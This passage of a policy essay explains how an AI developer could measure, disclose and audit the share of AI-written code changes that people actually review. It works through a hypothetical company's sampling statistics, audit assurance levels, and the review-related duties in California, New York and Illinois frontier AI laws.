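For 6 failures in 60, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 3.8% to 20.5%. If the true rate were 3.8%, a sample of 60 would contain 6 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 20.5%, a sample would contain 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Applied to 36,000 approvals, the interval gives between about 28,600 and 34,600 real reviews, or coverage of 69% to 83%. The usual shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 71% to 85%, which is a little too favorable to the company because the shortcut works poorly with so few failures.

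An auditor would care mostly about the lower end of the range, since overstating how well a control works is the more dangerous mistake. Using a one-sided interval, the company can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 70%.

The engineer was right to sample only approvals, because the other 5,500 changes already count as unreviewed. A sample of 60 from all 41,500 changes would have given a much wider interval, roughly 66% to 88%.

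The interval covers only sampling risk. If another 1,000 unreviewed changes are missing from both the list and the access logs, counting them would lower the estimate to 76%, but no calculation on the existing data would detect them.

Whether this matters depends on how the company will use the figure. Suppose its board decided in advance to tolerate a deviation rate of 15%, so that the company needs at least 85% to pass. It passes at 90% and at 86.7% but fails at 78%, and would fail even at the top of the interval.

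The result by stratum is harder to give. Suppose 4,300 of the 41,500 changes affect critical systems, and 3,900 of those have approvals. That is 90.7%, against 86.3% for everything else, and both figures are exact because they come from a full count. But only 7 of the 60 sampled approvals concern critical systems. All 7 hold up, but with so few items, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%. If the board cares most about critical systems, the engineer should draw a separate sample of 60 from those 3,900 approvals.

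### The resulting disclosure

The company could publish something like this:

> We estimate that people reviewed 78% of the AI-written production changes that went live from July 1 to September 30, 2026 (95% confidence interval: 69% to 83%). Our target was 85%. We publish this figure so that customers can judge how closely people check the software they use. A change is AI-written if AI wrote any part of it. It is reviewed if someone other than the person who started the agent read all of it and recorded a decision before it went live. If we have no evidence of this, we count the change as unreviewed. Each change counts once, whatever its size, and the median change had 24 lines. Our review system listed 40,000 changes. We compared the list with our servers' access logs and found 1,500 more, none of them reviewed. We can't detect changes that are missing from both. Of the 41,500 changes,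 36,000 had a recorded approval, including 90.7% of changes to critical systems and 86.3% of the rest. We checked 60 randomly chosen approvals, and for 6 we found no evidence that the approver had read the change. This sample is too small for a separate estimate for critical systems. We left out 3,200 changes to test code, of which people approved 1,400. Our last report gave 88%, based only on approvals in our review system. The same calculation gives 90% this quarter.

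A reader who thinks test code belongs in the population can add it back, which lowers the share with a recorded approval from 86.7% to 83.7%.

The last paragraph protects the company from an unfair comparison. Without it, coverage would seem to have dropped ten points since the last report, although the only comparable figures show a rise of two points. A company that improves its method will usually look worse at first, and it may not bother to improve if it can't explain the apparent decline.

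Existing disclosures provide some of this information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the use of coding agents by the company's researchers, such as 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organization by mid-August. It defines "researcher" broadly, as any member of that organization, and states that the metrics "cover most, but not all, usage". It doesn't give the amount of usage left out or a human review rate.

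One OpenAI chart shows how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks, excluding sessions with uncertain outcomes. To its credit, OpenAI discloses this exclusion, but readers would need the number of those sessions to know how much it matters.

### Who would prepare the figures

The 78% measures how many changes people read, but not whether reading them helped. Chan and colleagues propose measuring that with "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", the share of AI-generated research and engineering output that turns out to have defects, broken down by level of oversight.

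The company would randomly sample its pull requests, its analyses of experiments, and its logs of how people or systems monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with that review, what defects were found, how severe they were, and when they were found. The timing matters because careful reviewers find more defects, so carefully reviewed work can appear worse than work that nobody examined. Counting only the defects found after review removes this problem, but the comparison would still be skewed if teams save careful review for their hardest changes, as they probably do.

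The metric requires a system for tagging which parts of each output AI wrote, and most work mixes AI and human contributions. Chan and colleagues mention a labeling standard for AI-generated code that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, has proposed. The invented company also needs such tags to produce its list of AI-written changes.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate and expect it to take more effort than any of their other suggestions for tracking oversight inside companies. They also note that companies may define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit, which would make results hard to compare. The disclosure above would ease that problem because each company would have to publish its definition.

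Two of their easier metrics would help with the statement sooner:

- A permission list records which actions AI systems may take with which level of human approval, including none. It would show where the company never required review, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the rules for a failure to follow them.
- A survey on AI's role in high-stakes decisions could be part of the sign-off that a company already requires before, say, a large training run. Over a year, the sign-offs would add up to the list of decisions that a claim about reviewed research needs and that companies otherwise lack.

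The engineering team whose work the statement measures is also a poor choice to prepare it. Many large companies have an internal audit function, a group of employees or contractors who examine the company's controls and report directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain how an AI developer might set one up. They credit Schuett with being among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover organizational risks that tests of individual models miss.

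Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. A check on human review would mostly be a systems audit, in which auditors test whether controls such as logging and monitoring work in live operation. Gomez and colleagues expect systems audits to cost less than model audits and to go out of date more slowly, partly because ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills. That is encouraging for the invented company, whose most useful test compared two logs.

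Gomez and colleagues find it most flexible for a chief audit executive inside the company to bring in outside specialists as needed, which lets insiders handle the most sensitive material. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would span roughly three releases. A quarterly review statement seems a better fit, though they caution that frequent audits create friction for the teams involved.

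The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives developers a reason to assign this work to someone. Companies that sign it are expected to make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the work.

### Who would check them

Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. They are right about a figure meant for outsiders, because the people who prepare it depend on the company for their salaries. But an outside auditor of AI review could use the internal auditors' work after judging how competent and objective they are, as financial auditors often do.

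How much that auditor would catch depends on the level of assurance. Applied to the invented company, the four levels that Brundage and colleagues define would probably work out as follows:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Likely result for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements, over a few weeks or months | Confirms 90% |
| 2, moderate | Direct evidence from the areas sampled, over several months | Finds the approvals without evidence of reading, but may miss the 1,500 changes |
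| 3, high | The right to examine any system, over several years | Finds both |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to expose deliberate deception | Finds both, even if someone tried to hide the changes |

At the second level, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. According to the paper, such an audit can't detect problems in systems the auditor didn't sample. The 1,500 changes are that kind of problem. The auditor could still find them by asking for the access logs, so whoever commissions the audit should include a completeness test in the terms of the engagement.

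The paper also warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor's conclusion holds for the part examined but not for the whole company. One version, "portfolio blindness", is auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. In sampling terms, the auditor has tested one stratum and projected the result to all strata.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This extends to whole systems the rule that a single item counts as a deviation if it can't be tested.

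### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the first laws to check for a duty to define a review figure. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train very large AI models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

None of the three has a provision on safety frameworks, transparency reports or incidents that requires a review rate, or that requires claims about human review to state a population or unit.

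The core provision of the California law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of its own models. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal-use risk, by default every three months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

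New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lists almost the same contents for the framework. In its findings, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the law sets no common measure for the practices that a developer must describe "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add requirements, since it has the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

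Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the audit was done and what kind of information was reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

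The audit has to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American usage, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the AICPA's standards, which were written for financial statements and include rules on sampling. The Illinois General Assembly didn't specify how those standards apply to an AI safety framework. One auditor could reasonably conclude that any sample of AI work needs a defined population, while another could treat the phrase as a general call for professionalism.

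The laws could still affect review claims indirectly. All three forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbid large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. These bans would probably not cover a remark about programmers' productivity. But if a developer promised in its framework that humans would review every AI-written change to critical systems, the bans would cover that promise, and the developer would also have a legal duty to keep it.

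Each ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The invented company could probably defend its 90% before anyone compared the list with the access logs, but would have a much harder time afterward. This might tempt a company to skip the comparison, although a court could decide that publishing a figure without checking the list at all was unreasonable.

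Vague promises are also awkward under the Illinois audit, because if a framework promises "appropriate human review", the auditor has to decide what to test. A developer that names its population and sampling unit beforehand makes that decision itself.

### Cost, confidentiality and timing

The invented company's statement takes little work to produce. If checking one approval takes 20 minutes, the sample of 60 takes 20 hours. Checking 300 approvals would take 100 hours and would narrow the interval to about 75% to 81% if the failure rate stayed the same. Comparing the list with the access logs might take an engineer a few days the first time and much less after that.

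Outside assurance costs far more. Brundage and colleagues give rough estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Those audits would cover much more than a review rate, so it makes little sense to commission one for that figure alone. Adding the review statement to an audit that a developer must already buy, as in Illinois from 2028, should cost much less. Chan's defect metric is the item most likely to be too expensive for now, because it requires tagging.

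Confidentiality is a more serious objection, and it applies mainly to the results by stratum. A company that publishes the review rate for its access controls tells attackers where to look. Publishing the number of changes could also show competitors how fast the company is working. One possible compromise follows the three state laws, which let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. A company could likewise publish its overall rate, state that it has withheld the rate for critical systems, and give that rate to its auditor.

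Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors such material safely, for example on the company's premises or in "clean rooms", isolated environments from which nobody can take the data. The company should not withhold the definitions or the total size of its exclusions, because neither would help an attacker much and the overall rate means very little without them.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 53*. The legislature later dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

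Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature practices and want auditors to remain free to choose their own measures. A fixed measure also gives companies a reason to aim for the number, for instance by splitting changes into smaller ones.

These are arguments against prescribing the answers. A regulator could still require every published review rate to come with a stated population, unit and completeness test, and leave the choice of each to the company. Readers then couldn't directly compare a company that counts changes with one that counts agent runs. That drawback seems acceptable for the next few years, because nobody yet knows which unit will suit the way agents work. If a rule had fixed the pull request as the unit, the invented company could have left out the 1,500 changes that agents made directly on live systems, since none of them had a pull request.
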